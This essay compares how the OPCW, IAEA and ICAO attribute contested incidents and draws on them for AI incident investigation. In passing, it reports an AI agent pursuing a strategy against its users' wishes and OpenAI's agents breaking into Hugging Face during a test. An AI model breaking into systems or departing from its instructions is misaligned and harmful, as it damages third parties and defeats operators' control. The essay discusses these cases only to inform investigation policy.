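# Contested attribution by international bodies as a precedent for AI incidents

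## What it means to attribute an incident, and why states dispute it

Attribution is a finding that a particular person, group, company or state caused or carried out an incident. It goes further than fact-finding, which establishes what happened but may not say who did it. Attribution between states is hard because no police force has authority over them and the evidence is often on the suspected government's territory. States have therefore given parts of the work to international organisations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) deals with chemical attacks, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with the diversion of nuclear material, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), within narrow limits, with air disasters. No equivalent organisation exists for artificial intelligence, so anyone investigating a serious AI incident between hostile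 states would have to borrow from these three.

### Four questions about one attack

On the evening of 1 October 2016, a yellow gas cylinder hit a cave system in Kafr Zeita, a Syrian town near the city of Hama, about 300 metres from a hospital. More than nine years later, the OPCW (2026) published a report on the attack, written by its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), the staff who name perpetrators in Syria. The report separates four questions that people often treat as one.

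What happened is the plainest part of an attribution. The cylinder ruptured and released chlorine, which drifted through the valley. The gas injured 35 people whom the investigators could name and affected dozens more.

The cause is a separate matter, because a burst cylinder in a valley may have fallen from the air, or somebody may have put it there to frame an enemy. The IIT tested the possibility of staging against the chemical evidence, including the corrosion inside the cylinder and the condition of its brass valve. It concluded that the cylinder had dropped from a helicopter and burst on impact.

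Asking who did it moves the inquiry from objects to people. Here the IIT named the Syrian air force, whose helicopter had taken off from Hama Airbase, and the Tiger Forces, which controlled the flight. The IIT had "reasonable grounds to believe" this, a standard that requires sufficient and reliable information but less than the proof needed in a criminal court.

The IIT made no finding on legal responsibility because it has no authority to make one. It treats linking conduct to a person or entity as a factual finding, and the wrongfulness of that conduct and any resulting liability as legal questions. It is for the OPCW's member states to decide whether Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, and for a court to decide whether a commander committed a crime.

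A state can be found responsible for an incident even when a court acquits one of the people accused of it. A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 and killed 298 people. A Dutch court convicted some of the men accused and acquitted another, a Russian. UN News' *UN aviation council finds Russia responsible for downing of Malaysian Airlines flight* (2025) describes both that trial and a separate case that the Netherlands and Australia brought against Russia at ICAO. The ICAO Council agreed that their claims were well founded in fact and in law.

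### The OPCW and its three investigations in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* gives the OPCW three organs. The highest is the Conference of the States Parties, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. When consensus fails, the Conference decides matters of substance by two thirds of those present and voting. It elects the 41 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms. The Council considers suspected breaches and can refer grave and urgent ones to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Its threshold for matters of substance is two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* records that a draft budget failed there in October 2018 with 27 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. Governments judge suspected breaches through these two bodies, and none has a veto.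 Investigations fall to the Technical Secretariat, whose staff, including inspectors, work under a Director-General and are forbidden by the convention to take instructions from any government.

Three bodies investigated the chemical attacks in Syria in turn. In April 2014 the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), with Syria's acceptance, to determine whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons. Its mandate, as the OPCW describes it, does not include identifying who used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously passed *Resolution 2235* (2015), which provided for a UN–OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify those behind the attacks that the FFM had confirmed. The JIM's mandate lasted one year, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto an extension. Russia,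 a permanent member and Syria's ally, vetoed three in the autumn of 2017, and the mandate expired on 17 November. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that the FFM went on confirming attacks that nobody then attributed, until the OPCW's Conference voted in June 2018 to give that task to the Secretariat. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work a year later on cases that the JIM had left unresolved.

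### What the nuclear and aviation bodies do

IAEA inspectors check that states keep to their agreements on the peaceful use of nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure for breaches under the agency's statute. Inspectors must report a breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must tell the Security Council. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

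When an aircraft from one country crashes in another, the state where it crashed opens the inquiry. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* traces this rule to Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. Annex 13 to that treaty, as Imibo's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* reproduces it, makes preventing accidents the inquiry's sole objective and rules out apportioning blame or liability. The ICAO Council can still judge a dispute between states, as it did over MH17, but in a separate proceeding with a different purpose.

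Nuclear inspectors and crash investigators avoid some of the difficulty the OPCW faced in Syria. Nuclear inspectors usually know whose material they are counting, so the argument is mostly over what happened to it. Crash investigators can explain an engine fire without saying who is liable. In Syria, the dispute was over who the attacker was, and several armed forces were fighting over the same ground.

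### Why governments resist a finding

Naming the party responsible for an incident can expose it to consequences that describing the incident would not. When the Security Council set up the JIM, it also reaffirmed that it would respond to violations with measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows sanctions and force. Syria lost its voting rights at the OPCW in 2021, after the IIT's first findings against it. The new Syrian authorities have since recovered those rights, which the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office welcomed in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* (2026).

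The end of the JIM shows how hard it is to separate an objection to method from an objection to the result. Russia had supported the JIM's creation. When it first vetoed renewal, on 24 October 2017, it left open the possibility of supporting renewal after the JIM reported on a sarin attack at Khan Sheikhoun. The JIM then blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed renewal again on 16 and 17 November (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*).

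The United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) gives both sides' reasons on the final evening. Russia's Vassily Nebenzia said that an extension was possible only if the Council first corrected fundamental flaws, and that it should not rubber-stamp baseless accusations. Nikki Haley of the United States said Russia was shielding an ally. Japan's draft asked for just 30 more days, and for proposals on the JIM's structure and methods within 20 days. Egypt and Kazakhstan also had concerns about the JIM but voted for the draft. That counts against Russia's explanation, since a state that wanted better methods could have voted for a draft that would have started work on them.

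Russia's appeal over MH17 to the International Court of Justice includes most of the ways a state can dispute a finding. AP (2025) quotes its foreign ministry as contesting "jurisdiction, applicable law, factual findings and fatal procedural violations". Jurisdiction is the easiest to contest, because a government that denies an investigator's authority need not answer the evidence. In 2018 Russia argued that only the Security Council could attribute an attack to a state, and Iran argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW's staff no such role. Iran's claim is weaker than it sounds, because the convention already provided for investigations into whether a member state has used a chemical weapon. The International Peace Institute (2017) had pointed out that Article IX allows for these, although investigations under Article X need not identify anyone.

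Not naming the responsible party reduces states' resistance but doesn't end it. McLeish reports that Russia called in November 2018 for a drastic revision of the FFM's terms of reference, although the FFM named no one. The FFM's report on an attack at Douma also led to a long dispute over the facts themselves. The opposition went beyond diplomacy, too. The Dutch government said that in April 2018 it had caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters, preparing to break into its networks.

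A change of government can remove the obstacle. After Syria's president fled in December 2024, the new authorities gave the IIT full access to the country and to documents. Damascus had never cooperated with it before. Elsewhere, states still dispute attribution. The IIT's mandate covers only Syria, and in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents in Ukraine and asked other members to support an independent OPCW identification of those responsible.

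### Misuse and failure

Investigators could assume that a person had chosen the target of the helicopter over Kafr Zeita. An AI system might choose its own target, which changes the investigation. The incident could be AI misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm, or AI failure, in which the system acts outside its instructions.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests ten incidents, including both kinds, against eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. One was a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI to break into computers. In another, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) pursued a strategy at odds with what people wanted from it. The espionage campaign went straight to the highest category, which calls for international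 coordination, while the agent's case led only to an alert. A larger failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

An investigator of misuse is looking for a person, so the useful evidence is the account that sent the requests, who paid for it, how the requests were worded, whether the user tried to bypass the safeguards, and any tie to a government. An investigator of failure works more like a crash investigator, and wants to know what the operator (whoever set the agent running) asked for, which tools and permissions the agent had, what the developer (the organisation that trained the model) knew from testing, and at which step the agent departed from its instructions. If the logs contain no malicious instruction, that is a serious gap in a misuse case but may be the central piece of evidence in a failure case.

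The damage alone will rarely show which kind of case it is. A hospital network outage looks much the same whether it was deliberate or a malfunction, so investigators would have to preserve evidence of both from the first day. They should also expect the parties to choose the label that suits them. A government that ran a deliberate operation has strong reasons to call it a malfunction, and its victim has reasons to see a plan where there was none. Some cases will be mixed, as when an operator tells an agent to get into a network by any means and then disowns the route it took. The JIM's mandate reached organisers, sponsors and others "otherwise involved", which might cover that operator, but it has no category for harm that no person directed.

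Before any of this, Gomez and colleagues ask whether AI was a cause of the harm. Their criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a traceable chain of causes, and badly for harms that build up over many small interactions, where nobody can tell whether a single exchange made the difference. They tested the criteria themselves in a desk exercise about when to raise the alarm, which is easier to decide than whom to accuse. In a result that bears directly on hostile states, the criteria excluded a case of military AI targeting at an early step because existing rules on AI exclude military uses.

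### Where AI differs from the precedents

The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) could ask governments for information under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. No AI treaty defines a comparable offence or gives an inspectorate the authority to request such information. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in 2024, does not provide for investigators. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report serious incidents to domestic or European authorities, in most cases only after harm has occurred. General international law, such as the rules on the use of force, would still apply to a state that attacked another with AI, but no international body has the job of establishing that it did.

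Private companies hold the best evidence about an AI incident. The IIT had no power to compel cooperation either, but it could work from a cylinder, 53 witness statements and satellite images without the suspected government's help. The record of what an AI system did is mostly in the developer's logs and the account files of whoever hosted it, and those companies may themselves be under suspicion or answer to one of the governments in the dispute. Even a willing company sees only part of the event. Gomez and colleagues describe incidents in which the developer sees the dangerous request but not the harm, which happens on someone else's systems.

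Software can also be copied, which weakens attribution by elimination, a method that has worked well for the OPCW. According to the OPCW, the IIT concluded that only the armed group ISIL had the means, motives and capabilities to carry out the 2015 mustard gas attack at Marea. This reasoning requires a weapon that few actors can obtain. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with adequate hardware can run it without the developer's knowledge, and a thief can copy a closed model while leaving the original in place. Even if investigators prove which model caused the damage, they may still have many suspects.

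Evidence from an AI incident may also disappear sooner than evidence from a chemical attack. The FFM received the Kafr Zeita cylinder in April 2017, the OPCW kept it on its premises, and the IIT could still measure it years later. A developer may alter a model within weeks, change the hidden instructions and filters around it, or withdraw it from service, and after that nobody outside the company can test the system that was running on the day of the incident. But if the developer has saved an exact copy, with its settings, the evidence is easier to preserve and share than a chemical sample. Any number of laboratories could examine identical copies of the model, which do not degrade, while chemists have to divide a sample between laboratories and work on metal that has been corroding since the attack.

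## Getting a mandate when the Security Council is blocked

Investigators need a mandate before they can collect evidence. The authority to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria lapsed when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN–OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM). The OPCW's Conference restored that authority in June 2018 by a vote that no state could veto. Governments that want an international finding on an AI incident could face the same obstacle, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council mandate.

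### The special session and the vote

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can call a special session of the Conference of the States Parties if a third of the members, or 65 of the 193, support it. Britain and ten other states asked for one at the end of May 2018, and Sanders-Zakre reports that more than 64 had approved the request by early June. Less than three months before the request, somebody had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain had accused Russia. Britain, which drafted the new mandate, was therefore already in a dispute with Russia, the mandate's main opponent. DW's *OPCW can now assign blame for chemical attacks* (2018) quotes Russian diplomats who accused London of dragging the OPCW into its games.

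According to *Chemical Weapons Attacks* (Meier, 2018), an analysis for the German research institute SWP, Britain circulated a first draft on 13 June and revised it substantially after consulting other governments. Thirty states co-sponsored the revised text. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) shows that the 152 states at the session agreed on so little that they had to vote even on the agenda, which they adopted by 98 to 9. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the British draft. Britain and France spoke against all five, and none won more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their rival draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British draft had passed.

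The opponents were divided. Botswana, India, Namibia, the Philippines and Uganda supported none of the amendments but voted against the decision, while Algeria supported all five amendments but then did not vote against the decision.

The British draft passed on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, and McLeish counts 26 abstentions. Abstainers do not count towards the two-thirds majority that the Conference needs, so the sum is:

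82 ÷ (82 + 24) = 82 ÷ 106 ≈ 77%

The draft needed two thirds of the 106 votes cast, or 71, so Britain had 11 to spare. If abstentions had counted, the share would have been 82 of 132, or 62%, and the draft would have failed. Under the Executive Council's rule of two thirds of all members, it would have needed 129 votes in the Conference. Russia complained afterwards, correctly, that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision, but 87 of those had abstained or not voted. Whether abstentions count could also decide a vote on an AI mandate, which would probably draw many of them because few governments will want to choose between two states whose AI companies they depend on.

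A small doubt remains about procedure. Before a vote on a matter of substance, the chair must wait 24 hours and try to find consensus. Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, found no express record of such an attempt. The OPCW's press office told him that the members had followed all the rules. The session lasted about 35 hours, which left time for the delay.

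### What the decision permits

The preamble of the decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), cites these parts of the convention as its basis:

- Article VIII, paragraphs 19 and 20: the Conference may take decisions on any matter within the convention's scope, and it reviews compliance.
- Article VIII, paragraph 37: the Secretariat carries out verification.
- Article VIII, paragraph 40: the Secretariat must tell the Executive Council about doubts over compliance that it cannot resolve with the state concerned.
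- Verification Annex, Part XI, paragraph 26: investigators of a chemical attack must report any information that might identify the origin of the weapon.
- Article IX, paragraph 1, and Article XII, paragraph 4: members consult one another on disputed matters, and the Conference brings particularly grave cases to the UN.

Under the new power in paragraph 10, the Secretariat must make arrangements "to identify the perpetrators of the use of chemical weapons" in Syria by reporting all information potentially relevant to the weapons' origin. The power covers only attacks there for which the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) has determined that chemical weapons were used, or probably were, and on which the JIM has not issued a report. The Secretariat therefore could not reopen the case of the sarin attack at Khan Sheikhoun, for which the JIM had already blamed the Syrian government.

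The last condition is loosely worded. Paragraph 10 covers attacks that the FFM has confirmed "and cases for which" the JIM has not reported, which could mean that the second group adds to the first. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which the Secretariat created to do the work, read the second phrase as restricting the first. According to its first report, OPCW (2020), the IIT took up confirmed attacks on which the JIM "had not reached a final conclusion". That is slightly broader than cases without a report, since the JIM could have reported on an attack without concluding who was behind it.

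Paragraph 10 has no end date, which may be its most useful feature. The JIM had a yearly mandate, but the IIT's continues until the Conference changes it. Such a change would be a matter of substance, so opponents would themselves need a two-thirds majority. The OPCW published the IIT's fifth report under the same paragraph in January 2026.

The decision does not set a standard of proof, a method, or a procedure for hearing the accused state. The Secretariat chose its own methods and standard of proof without a vote by members, and described them in two notes that it sent to members for information in 2019.

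The decision offers much less to the rest of the world. In paragraph 19 the Conference affirmed that the perpetrators, organisers and sponsors of any chemical attack on a member's territory should be identified. Paragraph 20 allows the Director-General to provide technical expertise for this, but only if a member investigating an attack on its own territory asks for it, and a government that had used chemical weapons against its own population would not ask.

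### Whether the Conference had the power

Two days after the vote, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) set out the case against it. The ministry argued that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to attribute violations, and that members could create one only by amending the convention under Article XV, not by a decision at a special session of the Conference. It also argued that only the Security Council may coerce states and that attribution is a major element of that power. Finally, it objected that the Conference had passed judgment on the results of the JIM, a body the Conference had neither created nor controlled. Some states not aligned with Russia were also uneasy. Ecuador, which did not vote against the decision, wanted consensus for anything that might amount to an amendment.

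The reply to the amendment argument begins with Article VIII, which allows the Conference to consider any matter within the scope of the convention, expressly including the Secretariat's powers and functions. Paragraph 37 requires the Secretariat to carry out verification and any function the Conference delegates to it. The June decision mentions only the verification duty, but in the IIT's first report the Secretariat relied on the delegation clause and concluded that it had to comply.

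The reply also draws on Part XI of the Verification Annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. Its paragraph 26 requires investigators to report evidence of a weapon's origin, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the convention confirms that the annexes bind members as firmly as the articles do. The drafters had therefore expected inquiries into chemical attacks to produce evidence pointing towards a source. But paragraph 26 can't support the whole mandate, for three reasons:

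- It applies to investigations that begin under Article IX or X, whereas the FFM's inquiry into the 2018 attack at Douma, for example, rested on an agreement between the Director-General and the Syrian government, as SIPRI's *Strengthening Global Regimes* (2020) describes.
- It requires a team to report what it happens to collect and does not send anyone to look for a culprit.
- The origin of a weapon is not the same as its user. Rebels could fire a shell that they had captured from a government depot.

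Supporters therefore need the Conference's power to delegate as well, and Orakhelashvili, an international lawyer at the University of Birmingham, denies that this power covers attribution. He cites a 1996 opinion in which the International Court of Justice held that an organisation can follow every voting rule and still exceed its powers. In an earlier opinion, the court accepted UN peacekeeping forces, which the Charter does not mention, because they belonged to a kind of activity that the Charter assigns to the UN. Orakhelashvili argues that attribution fails this test because the OPCW verifies whether states possess chemical weapons, while attribution concerns what a state did in a conflict.

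Part XI contradicts that argument. It deals entirely with alleged use and gives inspectors the right to enter affected areas, take samples and interview victims, witnesses and medical staff.

Orakhelashvili has a better argument about the division of work inside the OPCW. The convention gives the Secretariat mostly technical and supporting tasks and sends doubts about compliance to the Executive Council. He reads the June decision as handing those doubts back to the Secretariat. But he accepts that the Conference could arguably have set up an attribution body of its own. If so, the dispute is mainly about which part of the OPCW should handle attribution. The decision also requires the Secretariat to report to the Executive Council and leaves findings of non-compliance to the political organs, so it departs less from the convention's division of work than he suggests.

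Although he considers the decision unlawful, he rejects Russia's position on the Security Council. He argues that establishing liability is not an enforcement action and so does not inherently belong to the Council alone. His own objection is practical. The Council could oblige Syria to cooperate with the JIM, while the OPCW has no comparable power, and he expected the new arrangements to achieve little. The IIT's first report weakens this prediction. A 2013 Security Council resolution already obliged Syria to give OPCW personnel immediate access to any site, but Syria kept the IIT out. The team still found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

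The decision looks lawful under the text of the treaty if the power to delegate covers identifying who used a weapon as well as where it came from.

Orakhelashvili's most useful criticism for anyone drafting a new mandate is that the Conference gave the Secretariat unlimited discretion. He asks what would happen if the Conference thought a finding was wrong but could not gather the majority to say so, a case the decision does not cover. The founding text of an AI body could avoid both problems by explicitly granting the power to attribute and including a procedure for correcting mistakes.

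### Three other routes round a veto

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, had already acted on Syria in December 2016. Its resolution 71/248 created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which collects, preserves and analyses evidence of serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011 and prepares files for criminal courts. Its remit is wider than chemical weapons, and the June decision requires the OPCW's Secretariat to share information with it. But the General Assembly cannot bind states, so the mechanism cannot enter a country without consent. It also cannot prosecute or try anyone, and its files are useful only if some court has jurisdiction. Meier noted in 2018 that Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court and that Russia had prevented the Security Council from referring the case there, which left national courts such as Germany's. After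 an AI incident, a similar body could start preserving logs and copies of models while governments were still arguing over who should judge the evidence.

The Secretary-General's Mechanism is older. The General Assembly set it up in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed it a year later, so the UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack reported by any UN member without a new vote. He has no standing inspectorate and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. In 2013, a UN team used the mechanism to investigate the attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It confirmed the use of sarin, but its mandate did not include identifying who was responsible, and it needed Syria's consent to enter. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in such cases Part XI requires the OPCW to cooperate closely with the Secretary-General and to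 lend him its resources if he asks. The mechanism matters most for biological weapons, whose treaty has no inspectorate. AI similarly has no organisation of its own, so the mechanism is a closer precedent for it than the OPCW is.

A state that has suffered an attack can also invite investigators. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance. The OPCW collected its own samples, and its designated laboratories confirmed the British identification of the nerve agent and found it almost free of impurities. The British government, not the OPCW, held Russia responsible. This route is quick and needs no vote, and the invited experts can confirm or refute a government's technical claims. Since 2018, paragraph 20 has also allowed them to help identify the perpetrator.

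An invitation gives investigators access only to the territory of the state that issues it. When the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020, doctors later moved him to Germany, which asked the OPCW for help. Its team took biomedical samples from him and found a nerve agent similar to ones on the convention's list of banned chemicals, but any evidence at the scene was in Russia. SIPRI records that Russia asked for OPCW experts on 1 October, and that the Director-General replied the next day that a team was ready once Russia said what expertise it wanted. Germany could not have used paragraph 20, because the poisoning did not happen on its territory. Similarly, the victim of an AI attack could give investigators access to its own damaged networks, but not to the developer's logs in another country.

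### What a majority mandate costs

States that lose a vote can refuse to recognise the result. Russia's Foreign Ministry immediately said it could not accept the decision as legitimate. The head of Russia's delegation, Georgy Kalamanov, told reporters that the OPCW was "a Titanic which is leaking", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018). OPCW members had usually decided by consensus, and Meier writes that they had never before made such a radical change to the organisation's procedures by majority vote.

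The mandate had no end date but still needed money, so within months its opponents tried to stop it through the budget. After the draft budget for 2019 failed in the Executive Council, Russia and Iran proposed amendments in the Conference that November. Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, reports that these would have severely cut the funds for attribution. The Conference rejected them and passed the budget by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. China objected that members should have adopted it by consensus. Russia and China also proposed a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision, which the Conference rejected by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions.

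Some sponsors of the June decision covered part of the cost of the investigations. Britain pledged £1 million, Sweden 2 million kronor and Denmark €80,000. Voluntary funding can keep an investigation going when its budget is blocked, but it also allows an accused government to say that its accusers are paying the investigators.

Consensus also broke down elsewhere. The conference that reviews the convention every five years ended in November 2018 without an agreed final document, partly because Syria opposed any reference to the JIM's findings. The chair issued a summary under his own name instead. In July 2020 the Executive Council adopted a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The decision needed 28 votes to pass.

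The majority vote did not cause all of this. Russia had already turned against the JIM, so it would probably have fought any body that blamed Syria. Some disputes had other origins. Shortly before the annual Conference was suspended in November 2018, for example, the United States had proposed a footnote on the status of Palestine, which other members received badly. Russia is also not the only state to have put pressure on the OPCW. Meier recalls that the United States forced out the organisation's first Director-General, José Bustani, in 2002 because it feared that inspections would undermine its case for war in Iraq.

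The outvoted states made the IIT's work harder but did not stop it. Similar obstruction might stop an AI investigation if the developer were based in one of the outvoted states and that state could withhold the logs and the model.

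## Investigating causes without assigning blame: the aviation model

Air-crash investigators rarely have to wait for a mandate. The Chicago Convention requires a state to open an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has a fatal crash on its territory, and no rival state can block the inquiry with a vote. Governments accept this partly because the investigators leave blame to others. The arrangement works well when an engine fails or a pilot makes a mistake, but much less well when the suspect is a government.

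### How an Annex 13 investigation runs

The thirteenth edition of ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), which took effect on 28 November 2024, sets out the procedure. It contains standards, which states are supposed to follow, and recommended practices, which they should try to follow. But a state that finds a standard impracticable can notify ICAO that its practice differs, under Article 38 of the convention, as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains. In 1951 ICAO's Council decided that three duties allow no such exception. The state where the accident happens must open the inquiry, let the state that registered the aircraft send observers, and give that state the report.

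The state where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation. Its investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere, and must have unrestricted access to the evidence. The state must protect the wreckage and, as far as possible, leave it undisturbed if another state involved wants to inspect it first. It may delegate all or part of the investigation to another state or to a regional investigation organisation, if both sides agree.

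If the lead state does nothing, the state of registry can ask in writing to take over the investigation. The states of the operator, the designer and the manufacturer are next in line, in that order. A state that receives no answer within 30 days should investigate with whatever information it has, but this does not give it the right to enter the crash site. When an aircraft comes down outside any state's territory, the state of registry leads the investigation.

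ICAO does not normally take part in accident investigations. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the organisation joins only when the responsible state asks, usually as an observer or to clarify the rules. The OPCW, by contrast, sent its own staff to investigate in Syria.

The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each send an accredited representative. The representatives can bring and supervise advisers from the airline and the manufacturer. They may visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the read-out of the flight recorders and join the discussion of causes. In return, they must hand over all relevant information and keep the findings confidential until the lead state agrees to release them.

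Any other state that supplies information, facilities or experts on request can also send a representative, although the lead state may limit that person to the matters their own state helped with. A state whose only connection is that its citizens were killed or injured can send only an expert, who may visit the site, see the facts that the lead state has cleared for publication and receive the final report.

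The annex sets these deadlines for the lead state:

| When | What the lead state does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days of the accident | Sends a preliminary report to the states concerned and, for larger aircraft, to ICAO | Standard |
| Within 30 days, if the accident draws heightened public attention | Publishes a preliminary report | Recommended |
| Before completing the final report | Gives the other states 30 days to comment on a draft, or 60 if one of them asks | Standard |
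| Within 12 months, if possible | Publishes the final report | Standard |
| On each anniversary until then | Publishes an interim statement on progress and safety issues | Standard |

Missing a deadline has few consequences. If the lead state publishes neither a final report nor an interim statement within a reasonable time, other participating states can ask it for permission to publish a statement on the safety issues. They should publish if it does not reply within 30 days, but they cannot if it expressly refuses.

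The right to comment is stronger, because the lead state must either amend its draft to include the substance of a comment or, if the commenting state prefers, attach the comment to the final report. Attached comments may cover only specific technical points on which the states could not agree. A dissenting government can therefore have its objection published without blocking the report. A mandate for AI incidents could usefully include this right, which the OPCW's June 2018 decision on Syria lacked.

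### Why the inquiry stays apart from the courts

An Annex 13 investigation must be separate from any proceedings to apportion blame or liability. Police and safety investigators can examine the same wreckage at the same time, but with different staff and for different purposes. If the safety investigators suspect a bomb, a hijacking or another act of unlawful interference, they must immediately make sure the aviation security authorities know.

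The annex also restricts what the lead state may release for purposes other than the investigation. The protected records are:

- cockpit voice and image recordings, and transcripts of them;
- statements that investigators took from witnesses;
- communications between people who were operating the aircraft;
- medical and private information;
- air traffic control recordings;
- the investigators' analysis and opinions;
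- the draft of the final report.

Most of these records contain what people said or thought. The list does not include the flight data recorder's raw readings of speed, altitude and engine settings.

A court can still obtain a protected record if it needs the record to settle an important disputed fact and the designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. In deciding, the authority must consider whether the record points to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. The final report is public, but ICAO recommends that states consider keeping it, or at least its analysis and conclusions, out of proceedings about blame.

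This secrecy is based on a prediction that pilots and controllers will say less after the next accident if they expect investigators to pass their words to a prosecutor. Investigators would then miss causes that they could have removed. The prediction is plausible, but the annex contains no data to support it.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from near-miss reporting in Denmark, which in 2001 gave pilots and air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported their own errors. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 in a year to more than 900. The same reform made reporting compulsory, so confidentiality may not explain the whole rise. A promise that is enough for a controller who might lose a licence over a near miss also may not be enough for a soldier who might go to prison for shooting down an airliner.

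The promise of confidentiality is weakest when witnesses fear their own government. The investigating state chooses the authority that decides whether to disclose what witnesses say, so the annex cannot protect those whose evidence would embarrass that state.

### Four airliners and a suspected state

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. ICAO's Council told its Secretary General to investigate. Soviet searchers recovered the flight recorders, the main evidence, from the sea within about two months, but Moscow kept this secret for almost a decade. Without the recorders, ICAO could only conclude in its December 1983 report that the airliner had most likely strayed because of an accidental navigation error, which did not conclusively refute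 the Soviet claim that it had been spying.

Russia handed the tapes to ICAO in January 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and ICAO completed the investigation that year. It found that the autopilot had held a constant heading instead of following the programmed route, and that the crew had failed to notice for more than five hours. Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was an American reconnaissance plane and had not done everything they could to identify it. The current annex obliges a state to reopen a closed investigation when significant new evidence becomes available. In this case, as later in Syria, the evidence became available because the government withholding it had fallen.

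On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials denied the shootdown for three days before admitting it. Iran led the inquiry because the aircraft had crashed on its territory. It kept the recorders until July, when French specialists read them in Paris. The investigators described how an air defence unit had misaligned its radar, and their final report, published in March 2021, concluded that the unit had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report did not explain why the unit had fired, and Ukraine rejected it as an attempt to hide the true causes.

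Many of the victims were Canadian citizens or residents, but this entitled Canada only to send an expert. Its government therefore set up its own forensic team, which found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack but held the Iranian authorities responsible for recklessness. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023. The cause given in Iran's report was probably true, but the report left out the orders and decisions that had put a missile crew in a position to make that mistake. The other states most wanted to know about those orders and decisions.

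ICAO's Council has since tried to address conflicts of interest among investigators. On 27 March 2026 it adopted an amendment that ICAO describes as a response to recent accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference, though it names none. New guidance suggests that a state with a conflict of interest delegate the investigation, invite ICAO or third countries to observe, and publish verified facts promptly. The amendment, which will apply from 23 November 2028, also clarifies that investigators must have access to all the evidence. Delegating and inviting observers will remain voluntary, so a state with a conflict of interest can still investigate alone.

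After a missile destroyed Flight MH17 in July 2014, Ukraine was entitled to lead the safety investigation because the aircraft had crashed on its territory. It delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens. Russian-backed separatists controlled the crash site. Russia told the Dutch Safety Board that it had not kept its raw radar data, then announced in 2016 that it had found some.

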